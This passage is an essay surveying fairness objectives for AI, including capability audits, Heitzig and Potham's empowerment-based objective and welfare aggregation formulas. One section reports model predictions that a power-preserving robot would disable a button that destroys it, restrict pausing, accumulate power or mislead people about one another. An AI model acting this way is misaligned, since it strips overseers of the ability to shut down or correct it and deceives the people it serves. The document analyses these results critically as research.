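In 2020 the philosopher Naomi Jacobs proposed capability-sensitive design, which combines Nussbaum's list with value-sensitive design, an established method for bringing human values into technology. She demonstrated it on a hypothetical therapy chatbot. London and Heidari think it usefully complements their model because it provides a procedure for learning from the people a system will affect. They add that making up a deficit isn't enough unless it helps people pursue what they value.

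Lundgard outlines a process of his own, which he adapts from the work of Murphy and Gardoni:

1. Choose the relevant capabilities together with the people the system affects.
2. Choose indicators for each capability, such as ratings, written testimony or counts.
3. Convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, unless it is better to leave it in words.
4. Combine the indicators, for example by averaging them.
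5. Redesign the system until everyone reaches a baseline, then raise the baseline.

For a hiring platform, he suggests the capabilities might include completing the test and contacting a human recruiter. The process has to protect minority interests as well as reflect the majority's, and participants may decide that nobody should build the system.

Averaging capability scores weakens the protection a baseline provides. Suppose a platform scores four capabilities and requires an average of at least 0.7. A blind applicant who can't complete the test scores 0 on that capability and 1 on the other three, so the applicant passes with an average of 0.75 despite having no chance of getting the job. Applying the baseline to each capability separately would avoid this, and would fit better with Nussbaum's view, which Lundgard endorses, that no single quantity can represent all capabilities.

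Raising the floor for as long as everyone can reach it turns the rule into maximin, because the process ends at the highest achievable minimum. A designer who chose a floor to avoid giving the worst off absolute priority would therefore have to decide when to stop raising it.

Ratti and Graves think the main question for an audit is which conversion factors a system's developers have assumed its users have. To answer it, the developers would first write a detailed account of how they built the system. Software would then search the account for passages relevant to conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists on the company's staff would compare these passages with their own analysis of what people need in order to benefit, then meet the developers to revise the design.

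In the example of the meal company, an audit of this kind could question several ordinary technical choices:

- **Eligibility.** The company may assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, which excludes many people without secure housing.
- **Data quality.** Scanned records are messy, so developers often discard them, although they may come from clinics in poorer areas.
- **Missing results.** A patient may have no test results because they can't get to a clinic, or because they monitor themselves at home and don't report it.
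- **Measuring success.** Judging the programme by patients' own glucose tests assumes that they know enough about their health to do the tests properly.

Because the audit checks for likely obstacles without measuring anyone's capability, it can be done before anyone is harmed, but it can't establish how many people are below a floor. It also depends on staff who may be reluctant to criticise their employer's product.

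Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026), in *CA-CI*, set thresholds for Nussbaum's ten capabilities as fixed conditions on how AI systems may use personal information. They grade a practice by whether people can convert what they have into a capability at its threshold level. If conversion is impossible, the practice violates people's dignity. If something impairs conversion but can be fixed, the risk is high and the operator must reduce it. If conversion is possible, the practice is legitimate. They want assessors to use these grades in the fundamental rights impact assessments that the EU's AI Act requires for some high-risk systems.

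For example, a test that doesn't work with screen readers makes conversion impossible for a blind applicant. If the employer offers another format on request, conversion is only impaired. These grades are easier to apply than a numerical threshold, but what counts as fixable depends on how much the operator has to spend.

Roemmich and colleagues also want operators to state the purpose of each use of information. An employer might introduce an assistant that summarises meetings and later use its stored data to estimate each worker's productivity. The data and the people who hold them haven't changed, so an assessment that ignored purpose could miss the new threat to workers.

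### Objections to measuring capability

Capability is hard to measure from records because it includes options people don't take, and records contain only what they did. Two applicants who never appeal look identical in a platform's logs, even if one is satisfied with the decision and the other can't find the appeal form.

Health researchers learn about people's options by asking them directly. *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease and Lewy body dementia* compares capability questionnaires with health questionnaires. The EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. A capability questionnaire asks whether people have the opportunity to live in ways they value. Someone with dementia may be physically able to leave home but lack the confidence or support to do it. Someone else may value the chance to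 join social activities but choose to stay in. People's answers can reveal options that logs can't. But people who have learned to expect little may overrate their opportunities. Sen objected to measuring satisfaction for a similar reason.

Researchers can also compare people who have the same resource. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* examines how digital training from employers translates into wellbeing for workers of different social classes in 27 European countries. A gap between groups with the same training suggests that something is hindering one group from benefiting from it, although the groups could also want different things.

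A second objection is that nobody agrees on the weights. In the hiring example, suppose the ability to complete the test gets a weight of 40% and the other four items get 15% each. If the second applicant lacks only that ability, and the third and fourth applicants both have it, the share of poor applicants rises from 50% to 75%, but the index rises only from 0.35 to 0.36. A company could choose whichever weights and headline figure suited it.

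An auditor can check whether a ranking depends on the weights by recalculating the capability index with every set of weights that participants consider reasonable. If one design ranks first every time, the participants don't have to agree on the weights. If the result changes, the auditor should report that the designs can't be ranked without a further value judgement.

Fixed lists can also be criticized as paternalistic, since experts decide what matters in other people's lives. Part of the answer is that a floor places demands on the operator and none on the user. London and Heidari give the example of people who work long hours because they love their jobs. These people may have little leisure, but they are below the floor only if they couldn't have chosen otherwise. *From digital companionship to capability building* applies similar reasoning to conversational AI for older adults. It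 rejects the assumption that all older adults are deficient in some way, and accepts that the technology may offer little to people whose goals don't require it.

The other part of the answer is participation, although Lundgard acknowledges that it can be slow and expensive. Ratti and Graves allow additions to Nussbaum's list but no removals. That seems a reasonable division of labour, with a short general list as the default and local participants deciding what each item requires in practice. Some paternalism remains, because participants still can't reject an item that none of them cares about.

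The hardest objection to answer is that companies will manipulate the indicators. One of Lundgard's indicators for being able to complete a test is that applicants submit it without reporting difficulties. A company could improve its score by making difficulties harder to report. Another is whether an app includes controls for customising its suggestions, which a company could satisfy with a menu few people ever find. A floor also gives companies an incentive to lift people just above it and stop there.

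Using several indicators makes manipulation harder. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) cites a review of just over 100 AI safety evaluations that found no single evaluation can reliably measure a system's impact on society. But a company that knows all the indicators can target them all, so outsiders also need to check what users can really do.

### A study that could settle whether the tests work

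London and Heidari leave empirical work for the future, and the examples from Jacobs, Lundgard, and Ratti and Graves are wholly or partly hypothetical. These works give reasons to think that capability tests would find harms that accuracy metrics miss, but no evidence that two auditors would reach the same verdict on the same system.

A study of one working system could measure what its users are able to do. Researchers might ask a random sample of a hiring platform's users to complete a test, reach a human recruiter and contest a refusal, and record who succeeds and how long it takes. This would reveal options that many users had never tried. The researchers should offer no help. Because the invitation itself may give people confidence, they should treat the results as an upper limit on what people can do unprompted.

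Two separate teams would meanwhile judge which users were below each floor, using only questionnaires and the platform's own indicators. The tests would be usable if the teams mostly agreed and their judgements predicted who succeeded, among disabled users as well as on average. The scores should also improve when the platform removes a barrier, such as a test that screen readers can't read, and stay the same when it hides the complaint form. The researchers would then tell the company which indicators counted, reward it for improving them, and run the trial again. If the scores rose but no more users succeeded, the indicators would be unfit for regulation. If the teams disagreed about a large share of users from the start, the floors couldn't serve as the public standard that Pogge asks for, though designers could still use the list to look for barriers.

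## An objective built on human power

The capability tests described so far depend on people to choose the capabilities and judge who has them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective that an AI system could calculate for itself. It measures how many possible goals each person could attain, then combines the results with a rule that gives most weight to the people with the least power. The system needs a model of how the world works and of how people would act if they had various goals, but it doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants.

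### Power as influence over the future

Their proposal responds to an older measure called empowerment, which leaves out goals altogether. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. If $A$ is a person's action and $S'$ is the state of the world that results, empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} \mathrm{MI}(A; S')$$

Here $\mathrm{MI}$ is mutual information, the number of bits an observer could learn about the action by seeing its result. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose actions. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about.

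The measure appeals to designers because a system can increase someone's empowerment without guessing their wishes. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) notes that a wrong guess can have poor consequences, and compares a good assistant to a parent who helps a child make important decisions instead of dictating the outcome.

But influence can be useless to the person who has it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two assistants over three time steps. The first lets a person flip one of seven switches, or none, at each step, but blocks all four of the person's possible goals. That gives 8 choices at each step and 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second freezes the switches and lets the person attain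 any one of the four goals at any one of the three steps, or do nothing. That gives only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, so a system that maximised empowerment would act like the first assistant.

The disagreement is usually milder. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random one-step situations and ranked them by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so the two rankings ordered roughly four out of five pairs the same way. Agreement is probably lower in practice, because every outcome in the simulation was a possible goal, so no influence was useless.

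### From goals to one person's power

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they wanted. Person $h$'s capability to attain goal $g$ from state $s$ is

$$C_{h,g}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ already holds in } s \\ 0 & \text{if events have ended without } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,C_{h,g}(s')\,] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

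where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor below 1. The expectation assumes that the person pursues $g$ and that everyone else, including the robot, behaves as the model predicts. If someone has an 80% chance of attaining a goal in exactly two steps and $\gamma_h$ is 0.9, their capability is $0.8 \times 0.9^2$, or about 0.65.

The axioms behind this formula require capability to depend only on how likely different courses of events are. Capability must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and 1 only when the goal already holds. Until the goal holds, capability must rise with the capabilities the person would have in the possible next states. If two states share part of their outlook, that part can't affect which state ranks higher. These conditions still allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for practical reasons.

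Individual power combines a person's capabilities over all their possible goals:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_{h,g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

Each part of the formula follows from conditions on what should count as more power. It has to be a sum because improving any capability must increase power, goals on which two situations agree must not affect the comparison, and adding an unreachable goal must change nothing. The terms must be powers of $C$ because discounting every goal equally must not change the ranking. The formula takes a logarithm because total power over two independent parts of life must equal the sum of the power over each.

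The exponent $\zeta$ has to be greater than 1 because of an axiom that favours reliability. Leaving discounting aside and counting only the goals listed, $\zeta = 2$ gives these results:

| Chance of attaining each goal | Sum of squares | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 bits |
| ½, ½ | 0.5 | −1 bit |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.29 bits |

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes therefore has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses with four different outcomes between them. If $\zeta = 1$, both would have 1 bit of power.

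Less attractively, the last two rows show that making one goal nearly certain and the other nearly impossible increases a person's power, even though the average chance of success is the same. The rule for combining goals therefore favors unequal chances, contrary to maximin, and a capability floor on the second goal would forbid the change.

Heitzig and Potham recommend $\zeta = 2$ mainly because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person with full control over $k$ outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, and a person facing $k$ equally likely outcomes with no control has $-\log_2 k$. But another of their axioms requires every state to satisfy at least one possible goal. This prevents power from being negative and removes the symmetry, so this reason for choosing 2 is weak.

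### From one person to a group

An assistant that empowers one person can take power from others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase a user's empowerment in small grid worlds shared with a bystander. They estimated empowerment from how the people in the grid actually moved, without searching for the maximum. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what they could do. In one layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant could have moved the box but didn't because the user never had a goal in that corner.

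Yang and colleagues then tried maximising the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the first kind of assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The user attained fewer goals as a result. A sum also allows a large gain for one person to make up for the other's loss, which Heitzig and Potham want to limit. They define group power as

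$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The formula belongs to a family of inequality-averse functions that economists use to measure welfare. Under its axioms, everyone counts equally, group power rises with each person's power, and people unaffected by a choice don't influence the ranking of options. Someone with unlimited power must add nothing to the total, and discounting everyone's goals equally must not change the ranking.

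Either of two further conditions is enough to determine the form of each person's term. One is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. The other is that some losses are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. Requiring additivity in the one-person case then gives the outer logarithm.

Suppose $\xi = 2$ and four people have 1 bit each. Each contributes $2^{-2}$, or a quarter, to the sum, so the sum is 1 and group power is 0. If one of them loses their last bit, that person's term rises to 1. The sum then stays above 1, and group power stays negative, however much power the other three gain.

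Heitzig and Potham prove that this protection holds against $k$ other people who start with 1 bit each whenever $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. It can fail with one more person. When $\xi = 2$, for example, raising four others from 1 bit to above 2 bits outweighs taking a fifth person's last bit. To extend the guarantee to a city of a million, $\xi$ would have to be about 20.

As $\xi$ grows, the person with the least power dominates the sum. If $m$ is the lowest individual power among $n$ people, then

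$$m - \frac{\log_2 n}{\xi} \;\le\; \frac{P(s)}{\xi} \;\le\; m$$

so ranking options by group power approaches maximin. It also breaks maximin's ties in the way leximin does, since a gain to anyone always counts for something. The earlier choice between 55, 100 and 100 points and 56 points for everyone shows how slowly the limit arrives. If ten points are worth 1 bit, group power favours the unequal option until $\xi$ reaches about 16. At $\xi = 2$ the rule gives strong priority to the worst off without the extreme sacrifices that maximin can require.

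Adding a person with finite power always lowers group power $P$, even if that person is doing well and nobody else loses anything, because each such person adds a positive term to the sum. Heitzig and Potham keep the set of people fixed but expect problems with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human when a system operates on a very large scale.

### Time, uncertainty and a constraint on power

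The robot also has to weigh present power against future power, and safe plans against risky ones. Long-term power does both:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\,[\,D^{\rho}\,], \qquad D = \sum_{k \ge 0} \frac{\gamma_r^{k}}{2^{\eta P(s_{t+k})}}$$

Here $D$ adds up a term for the present moment and each later one, and each term is larger when group power is lower. The robot has its own discount factor, $\gamma_r$, while $\eta$ sets the penalty for unevenness over time and $\rho$ the penalty for uncertainty. Under the axioms for time, moments that two histories share do not affect their ranking, power sooner ranks above power later, and discounting all goals equally again leaves the ranking unchanged. Similar axioms apply to uncertainty, and in both cases three forms remain possible, including a plain weighted sum or average. Heitzig and Potham choose the forms that favour steady and predictable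 power because they want the robot to have those incentives.

Suppose $\eta = \rho = 1$ and there is no discounting. Group power of 1 bit followed by 3 bits gives a long-term score of 0.68, while 2 bits at both time steps gives a score of 1. Adding time steps lowers the score, just as adding people lowers group power. One time step at 1 bit scores 1, but two score 0. A designer would therefore have to compare only plans of equal length, or the robot might choose a future that ends early.

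The more long-term power an action leads to, the more likely the robot then is to choose it. Under this "soft" maximisation, the best-scoring action is the most likely choice but not guaranteed. Heitzig and Potham prefer it to full maximisation because their formula almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised the formula might drive those aspects to very bad levels.

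They also suggest using power as a constraint while the system pursues some other objective. The simplest version requires that long-term power never fall below its starting level:

$$L(s_t) \ge L(s_0)$$

In another version, the robot may act only if the expected result is at least as good as keeping group power at its present level forever. It could then help a particular user in any way that passes this test.

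Heitzig and Potham warn that the first kind of constraint may be impossible to satisfy. For example, a person with a progressive illness may lose options whatever the robot does, so every action might violate the constraint. Even when the constraint can be met, it protects the group's score rather than each person's power. If $\xi = 2$ and two people have 1 bit each, one may fall to 0.6 bits as long as the other rises to 2. A capability floor of 1 bit wouldn't allow that exchange.

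### What the robot would probably do

Heitzig and Potham prove several predictions about toy models with one person in them. In the first, the robot decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. If $\beta$ measures how accurately the person chooses, the best number is approximately

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $\beta = 2$, the person is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the intended option as any particular wrong one. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could, whereas $\zeta = 2$ gives a menu of six. The person will still pick the intended option from that menu only 60% of the time. Raising $\zeta$ to 3 would shorten the menu to three options and raise the success rate to 79%.

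The robot also asks for confirmation when a command might be a mistake. Suppose a person chooses wrongly 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. Their capability to get what they want is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks once. A second question would lower it very slightly, because the delay and the extra chances of error outweigh the benefit of checking again. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. If it can, it will also commit in advance to how it will respond to people's actions, since people plan better when they know what it will do.

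The results about switching the robot off are less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham give the robot control over two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most cases the robot disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the robot's help. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless people are too likely to press it or rely too much on the robot.

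In the paper's numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot allows pausing if the person's chance of pausing it at each step is below about 1 in 11. That limit comes from raising the number of bits to a negative power, whereas the formula for long-term power has the bits in the exponent. Using that formula with $\xi = 2$ and $\eta = 1$, the limit falls to about 3 in a million. If the robot's help were worth only 2 bits, the limit would be about 1 in 5. The general prediction still holds, but a robot that people depend on heavily would allow pausing only if the chance of it were far lower than the example suggests.

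Heitzig and Potham's other predictions are conjectures without a formal analysis. They expect the robot to follow social norms, usually divide resources equally, and withhold dangerous tools from people who might hurt themselves. But while helping people it might gain more power than they do, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also mislead people about one another if that helped them attain more goals. For example, if people cooperate only when they expect others to, the robot could persuade everyone that the rest are more cooperative than they are. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between people's beliefs about others and the predictions of the robot's model.

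The experimental evidence is thin. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) used slightly different formulas to train a robot in one small grid world, where a locked door separated the only person from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, open the door and move out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce useful help, but neither the experiment nor the proved results address how the robot would treat two people with competing interests.

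The 2026 paper announces a companion with methods for larger problems and empirical tests, but the companion doesn't appear to have come out by early December 2026. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, don't claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself. The LessWrong post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that a formal measure of empowerment may be a poor target for an AI agent to optimise.

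### Whether counting goals measures capability

Heitzig and Potham say that the capability approach inspired their measure, and it shares important features with Sen's idea. The measure covers what people could do as well as what they actually do, and it reflects differences in what they can get from the same resources. In the earlier example of equal transport subsidies, if each combination of trips is a possible goal, Tom's 231 combinations give him 7.9 bits of power and Maya's 15 give her 3.9.

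Sen defines capabilities in terms of the lives people have reason to value, but this measure deliberately excludes value. One of its axioms, neutrality, requires that power depend only on how attainable goals are, not on what they are. Being able to see a doctor therefore counts for no more than being able to move a pebble across the garden. Heitzig and Potham want to avoid judging which goals matter more, partly because it is hard to draw up the list of basic capabilities that London and Heidari's model needs.

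The designer still has to make these judgements when deciding what counts as a separate goal, and that decision can determine whether a change counts as a gain or a loss. Suppose the city again replaces Maya's subsidy with a free shuttle that takes her to work on up to 20 days a month but never to see friends. She now has 21 possible combinations, so her power rises to 4.4 bits. But if the only possible goals are getting to work at least once and seeing friends at least once, her power falls from 1 bit to 0.

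Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that this could distort the measure or let someone manipulate it. As an alternative, they propose treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. This makes manipulation harder, but the result still depends on how much detail the world model contains. A model that recorded every shuttle trip but only one kind of social visit would still skew the measure towards the shuttle.

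They also suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals people are likely to have and gives them more weight. Pebbles would then count for very little. But a person's likelihood of pursuing a goal doesn't measure how much reason they have to value it, so the weights could repeat the problem Sen found with satisfaction. If Maya had stopped trying to see her friends because the buses had steps, the robot would learn to give that goal less weight. For the objective to measure capability in Sen's sense, the weights would have to come from something like the public reasoning he recommends, so the robot could no longer work them out from its model alone.

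## The case for total welfare, and the objectives in between

Heitzig and Potham's formula gives extra but limited weight to people with little power. Many other formulas also lie between a plain sum and maximin. Most have a parameter that sets how much extra priority the worse off get, though utilitarians think they should get none.

### How a total can benefit nearly everyone

The utilitarian case is strongest for systems that make many decisions about the same people. Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, defend benefit-cost analysis, which approves any project whose total benefits exceed its total costs. Some people may lose from a single project, but Zerbe and Scott argue that applying the test consistently to many projects is likely to make everyone better off.

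Suppose a platform's users all start at the same level, and it can make 100 changes, each of which gives 3 points to a random half of the users and takes 2 from the other half. Applying maximin to each change separately would rule out all 100, because each would push somebody below the starting level. Maximising the total would require every change. The average user would then gain 50 points, and fewer than 2% of users would end up worse off. After 400 such changes, only about 1 user in 40,000 would be worse off.

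The argument fails when the same people keep losing. If the same one in ten users lost every time, the average gain would still be 50 points, but each of those users would lose 200. Algorithms are prone to this because a model that misreads a dialect or an unusual medical history may repeat the mistake in every decision. Later gains also can't compensate someone who has died for lack of treatment. An operator who relies on this argument should therefore add up each person's gains and losses over time to check that they even out.

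Utilitarians also object to how much total welfare can be lost by giving the worst off absolute priority. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, describe a case where maximin divides a budget so that everyone benefits equally, even though one person is extremely expensive to help. Suppose 99 patients gain 1 point for each unit of money and the hundredth gains 0.001 points. With 1,000 units to spend, maximin gives about 910 to the hundredth patient, and all 100 patients gain 0.91 points. Spending everything on the other 99 would give each of them 10.1 points.

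Limiting what one patient can receive makes maximin's result worse. With a limit of 100 units, the hundredth patient gains only 0.1 points, and maximin is satisfied even if everyone else gains only 0.1, which would leave 890 units unspent. Leximin would spend the rest on the other patients. Without the limit, leximin and maximin would choose the same division.

### Extra weight without absolute priority

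Prioritarians agree that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but they limit how much more. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne contrast utilitarianism, which gives the worse off no priority, with leximin, which gives them absolute priority, and explore whether a theory can give them something in between.

The usual prioritarian formula adds up people's levels after applying a function $g$ that rises more and more slowly:

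$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(u_i)$$

If $g$ is the square root, raising someone from 40 to 41 counts 1.5 times as much as raising someone from 90 to 91.

Utilitarians accept that an extra dollar usually adds more to a poor person's well-being than to a rich person's. Prioritarians also give extra weight to gains in well-being for people who have less of it. A designer who scores people by income may therefore need two adjustments, one to convert income into well-being and another to give priority to people with less well-being.

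Otsuka's example of the family choosing between a city and a suburb raises a difficulty for prioritarians. If the family has one child, who is equally likely to turn out healthy or disabled, the suburb offers higher expected well-being. But the city has the higher average square root of well-being, 3.82 against 3.72, so a prioritarian who uses that average would choose the city, which gives the child worse prospects and benefits nobody else. Prioritarians can avoid this by applying $g$ to each person's expected well-being instead of to each possible outcome.

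Limited priority has another drawback. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) describes the "tyranny of aggregation", in which a tiny gain to enough well-off people justifies a much larger sacrifice by the worst off. Anyone who rejects this and accepts replication invariance must also accept maximin. Replication invariance means that copying the whole population, so that there are ten people at each level instead of one, doesn't change which option is better. But maximin lets a tiny gain to the worst off outweigh substantial losses to any number of others, which the paper calls the "tyranny of non-aggregation".

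If the objective sums the square roots of people's welfare, one person's fall from 40 to 20 is outweighed once 352 people at 90 gain a tenth of a point each. Under a plain sum, 200 people are enough. Using $g(u) = -1/u^4$ raises the number to about 87,000, still a small fraction of the users of a large online service. A weighting that seems generous to the worst-off in a hospital may therefore offer them little protection on a platform with a billion users.

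### Power means

The best-known family of formulas between the sum and the minimum is the power mean:

$$M_p(u) = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

The parameter $p$ can be any number up to 1. The formula gives the ordinary mean at $p = 1$ and the harmonic mean at $p = -1$. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the lowest level as $p$ goes to minus infinity. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that this is the only family that satisfies several standard axioms, including treating everyone alike and giving the same ranking when all levels are multiplied by the same number.

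Two of the three policies from the earlier example show what $p$ does.

| Power mean | Policy A (90, 80, 40) | Policy B (70, 65, 55) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean, $p = 1$ | 70.0 | 63.3 | A |
| Geometric mean, $p \to 0$ | 66.0 | 63.0 | A |
| Harmonic mean, $p = -1$ | 61.7 | 62.7 | B |
| Minimum, $p \to -\infty$ | 40.0 | 55.0 | B |

The choice switches at about $p = -0.76$, so lowering $p$ from −0.7 to −0.8 raises the third group from 40 to 55 and drops the first group by 20 points. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in $p$ can lead to dramatically different policies.

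The parameter works as an exchange rate. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, use an equivalent formula with $\alpha = 1 - p$. For small changes, one point gained by someone at level $u_i$ makes up for a loss of

$$\left( \frac{u_j}{u_i} \right)^{1-p}$$

points by someone at a higher level $u_j$. If the second person is twice as well off, that is 1 point when $p = 1$, 2 points when $p = 0$, 4 points when $p = -1$ and 1,024 points when $p = -9$. Whoever chooses $p$ is choosing these numbers. Chen and Hooker complain that the parameter has no apparent meaning outside the formula, so it isn't obvious which value suits a given application.

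Because the exchange rate depends on ratios, the scores need a meaningful zero. If the agency added 100 points to every score under both policies, the harmonic mean would rank A higher again. Years of healthy life have a natural zero, but satisfaction ratings from 1 to 5 don't.

Another objection, from Chen and Hooker's survey, is that when $p$ is 0 or less, the formula can rate perfect equality and extreme inequality as equally good. The geometric mean, for example, is the same for two people at 50 each as for one at 1 and the other at 2,500. The harmonic mean gives the worse-off person more protection. If one of two people at 50 falls to 25, no gain to the other can make up for it.

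### Weights by rank

Gini-type formulas, which take their name from the Gini coefficient of inequality, attach weights to positions. If $u_{(1)}$ is the lowest level and $u_{(n)}$ the highest, they rank policies by

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,u_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n$$

where the weights add up to 1. Weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 select policy A, by 61.7 to 60.8. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 select B, by 59.5 to 57.

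With the first set of weights, a point for the lowest group counts three times as much as a point for the highest, whether the gap between them is 50 points or one. Adding the same number to every score makes no difference, so these formulas don't need a meaningful zero. But they give the lowest group the same priority whether it is barely behind or desperate.

Somebody also has to choose a weight for every position. The simplest version avoids this by mixing the mean with the minimum:

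$$(1-\beta)\,\bar{u} + \beta\,u_{(1)}$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the mean and $\beta$ is the share of the weight reserved for the lowest level. Policy B scores higher if $\beta$ is above 4/13, or about 31%. The formula weights everyone above the lowest level equally, so it gives the second-worst-off group no priority over the best-off.

### Formulas that switch at a threshold

In 2012 Hooker and Williams proposed a formula with a parameter $\Delta$ that has the same units as the benefit itself. For two people, it follows maximin while their levels are within $\Delta$ of each other and maximises the total when the gap is larger. The idea is to stop equalising when it becomes too expensive. For $n$ people it becomes

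$$W(u) = (n-1)\Delta + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{u_i - \Delta,\; u_{(1)}\}$$

The formula counts anyone within $\Delta$ of the lowest level as disadvantaged and assigns them that level. Raising the lowest level therefore counts once for each disadvantaged person. A $\Delta$ of zero gives the plain sum, and a large enough $\Delta$ gives maximin. Policy B scores higher than policy A when $\Delta$ is above 22.5.

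Chen and Hooker's survey also extends the opposite idea to any number of people. This version maximises the total while gaps are small, but does not count further gains to anyone already more than $\Delta$ above the lowest level. Policy B now scores higher when $\Delta$ is below 35. A large $\Delta$ therefore favours equality in the first formula and the total in the second, so anyone setting $\Delta$ has to know which formula the system uses.

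The parameter $\Delta$ is easier to discuss than an exponent. A health authority could decide that anyone within five healthy years of the worst-off patient deserves priority. But Hooker and Williams's formula can give a lower result when points move from a better-off person to a worse-off one. Suppose $\Delta$ is 30 and three people have 40, 50 and 90 points. Moving 10 points from the best-off person to the middle one lowers the result from 200 to 190, because the middle person's level doesn't count.

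Chen and Hooker's 2020 version partly fixes this by optimising for the worst off, then the second worst off, and so on, with a threshold throughout. In their tests on healthcare funding and emergency shelters, the method took at most 18 seconds for each value of $\Delta$. It can still penalise some transfers from a better-off person to a worse-off one, which the reversed formula doesn't do.

### Priority that changes with circumstances

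People may want to give the worst off different amounts of priority at different times. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) starts from the fact that hospitals usually treat the sickest patients first, but in a crisis give scarce equipment to those most likely to survive. The main goal of New York's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in a pandemic was to save the most lives.

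Echenique and colleagues let the weight on the worst off rise with overall welfare $v$. In their simplest example, that weight is $v$ itself:

$$v = (1-v)\,\bar{u} + v\,u_{(1)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \frac{\bar{u}}{1 + \bar{u} - u_{(1)}}$$

Suppose two patients have survival chances of 60% and 30%, and the only ventilator would multiply either chance by 1.5. Giving it to the weaker patient scores 0.49, against 0.46 for the stronger one. If both patients' chances were a third as high, giving it to the stronger patient would score higher, by 0.18 to 0.17. With a power mean, dividing everyone's chances by three wouldn't change the ranking.

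Switching from maximin to maximising the average when welfare falls below some level can produce a contradiction. Suppose a hospital maximises average survival when welfare is below 0.5 and follows maximin otherwise. If it maximises the average, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and welfare is 0.6, so it should have followed maximin. If it follows maximin, the weaker patient gets the ventilator and welfare is 0.45, so it should have maximised the average. Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the welfare level used to set the weight match the one that results.

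They also describe formulas that give the worst off more priority as welfare falls. As an application, they cite governments that responded to crises by shifting education money towards vulnerable students. So existing practice doesn't even establish whether priority for the worst off should rise or fall as welfare falls.

### A thinner veil and a weaker adversary

Two results connect these formulas to Rawls's thought experiment. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes training a model $h$ to minimise

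$$L(h;\lambda) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\lambda\,\ell_i(h)} \right)$$

where $\ell_i(h)$ is the loss of person $i$. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, this approaches the mean loss. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, it approaches the largest loss of any individual.

Rigobon interprets the formula as a relaxed veil of ignorance. As in Harsanyi's version, the person behind the veil has an equal chance of being anyone in the data. The parameter $\lambda$ measures how much that person dislikes risk, and a stronger dislike moves the result towards maximin.

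Rigobon suggests setting $\lambda$ according to the risk appetite of the people a model affects, with higher values for decisions such as credit and criminal justice. That would at least make $\lambda$ measurable. But, as Otsuka's family example shows, how much risk people accept for themselves may differ from how much they think one person should lose for another's sake.

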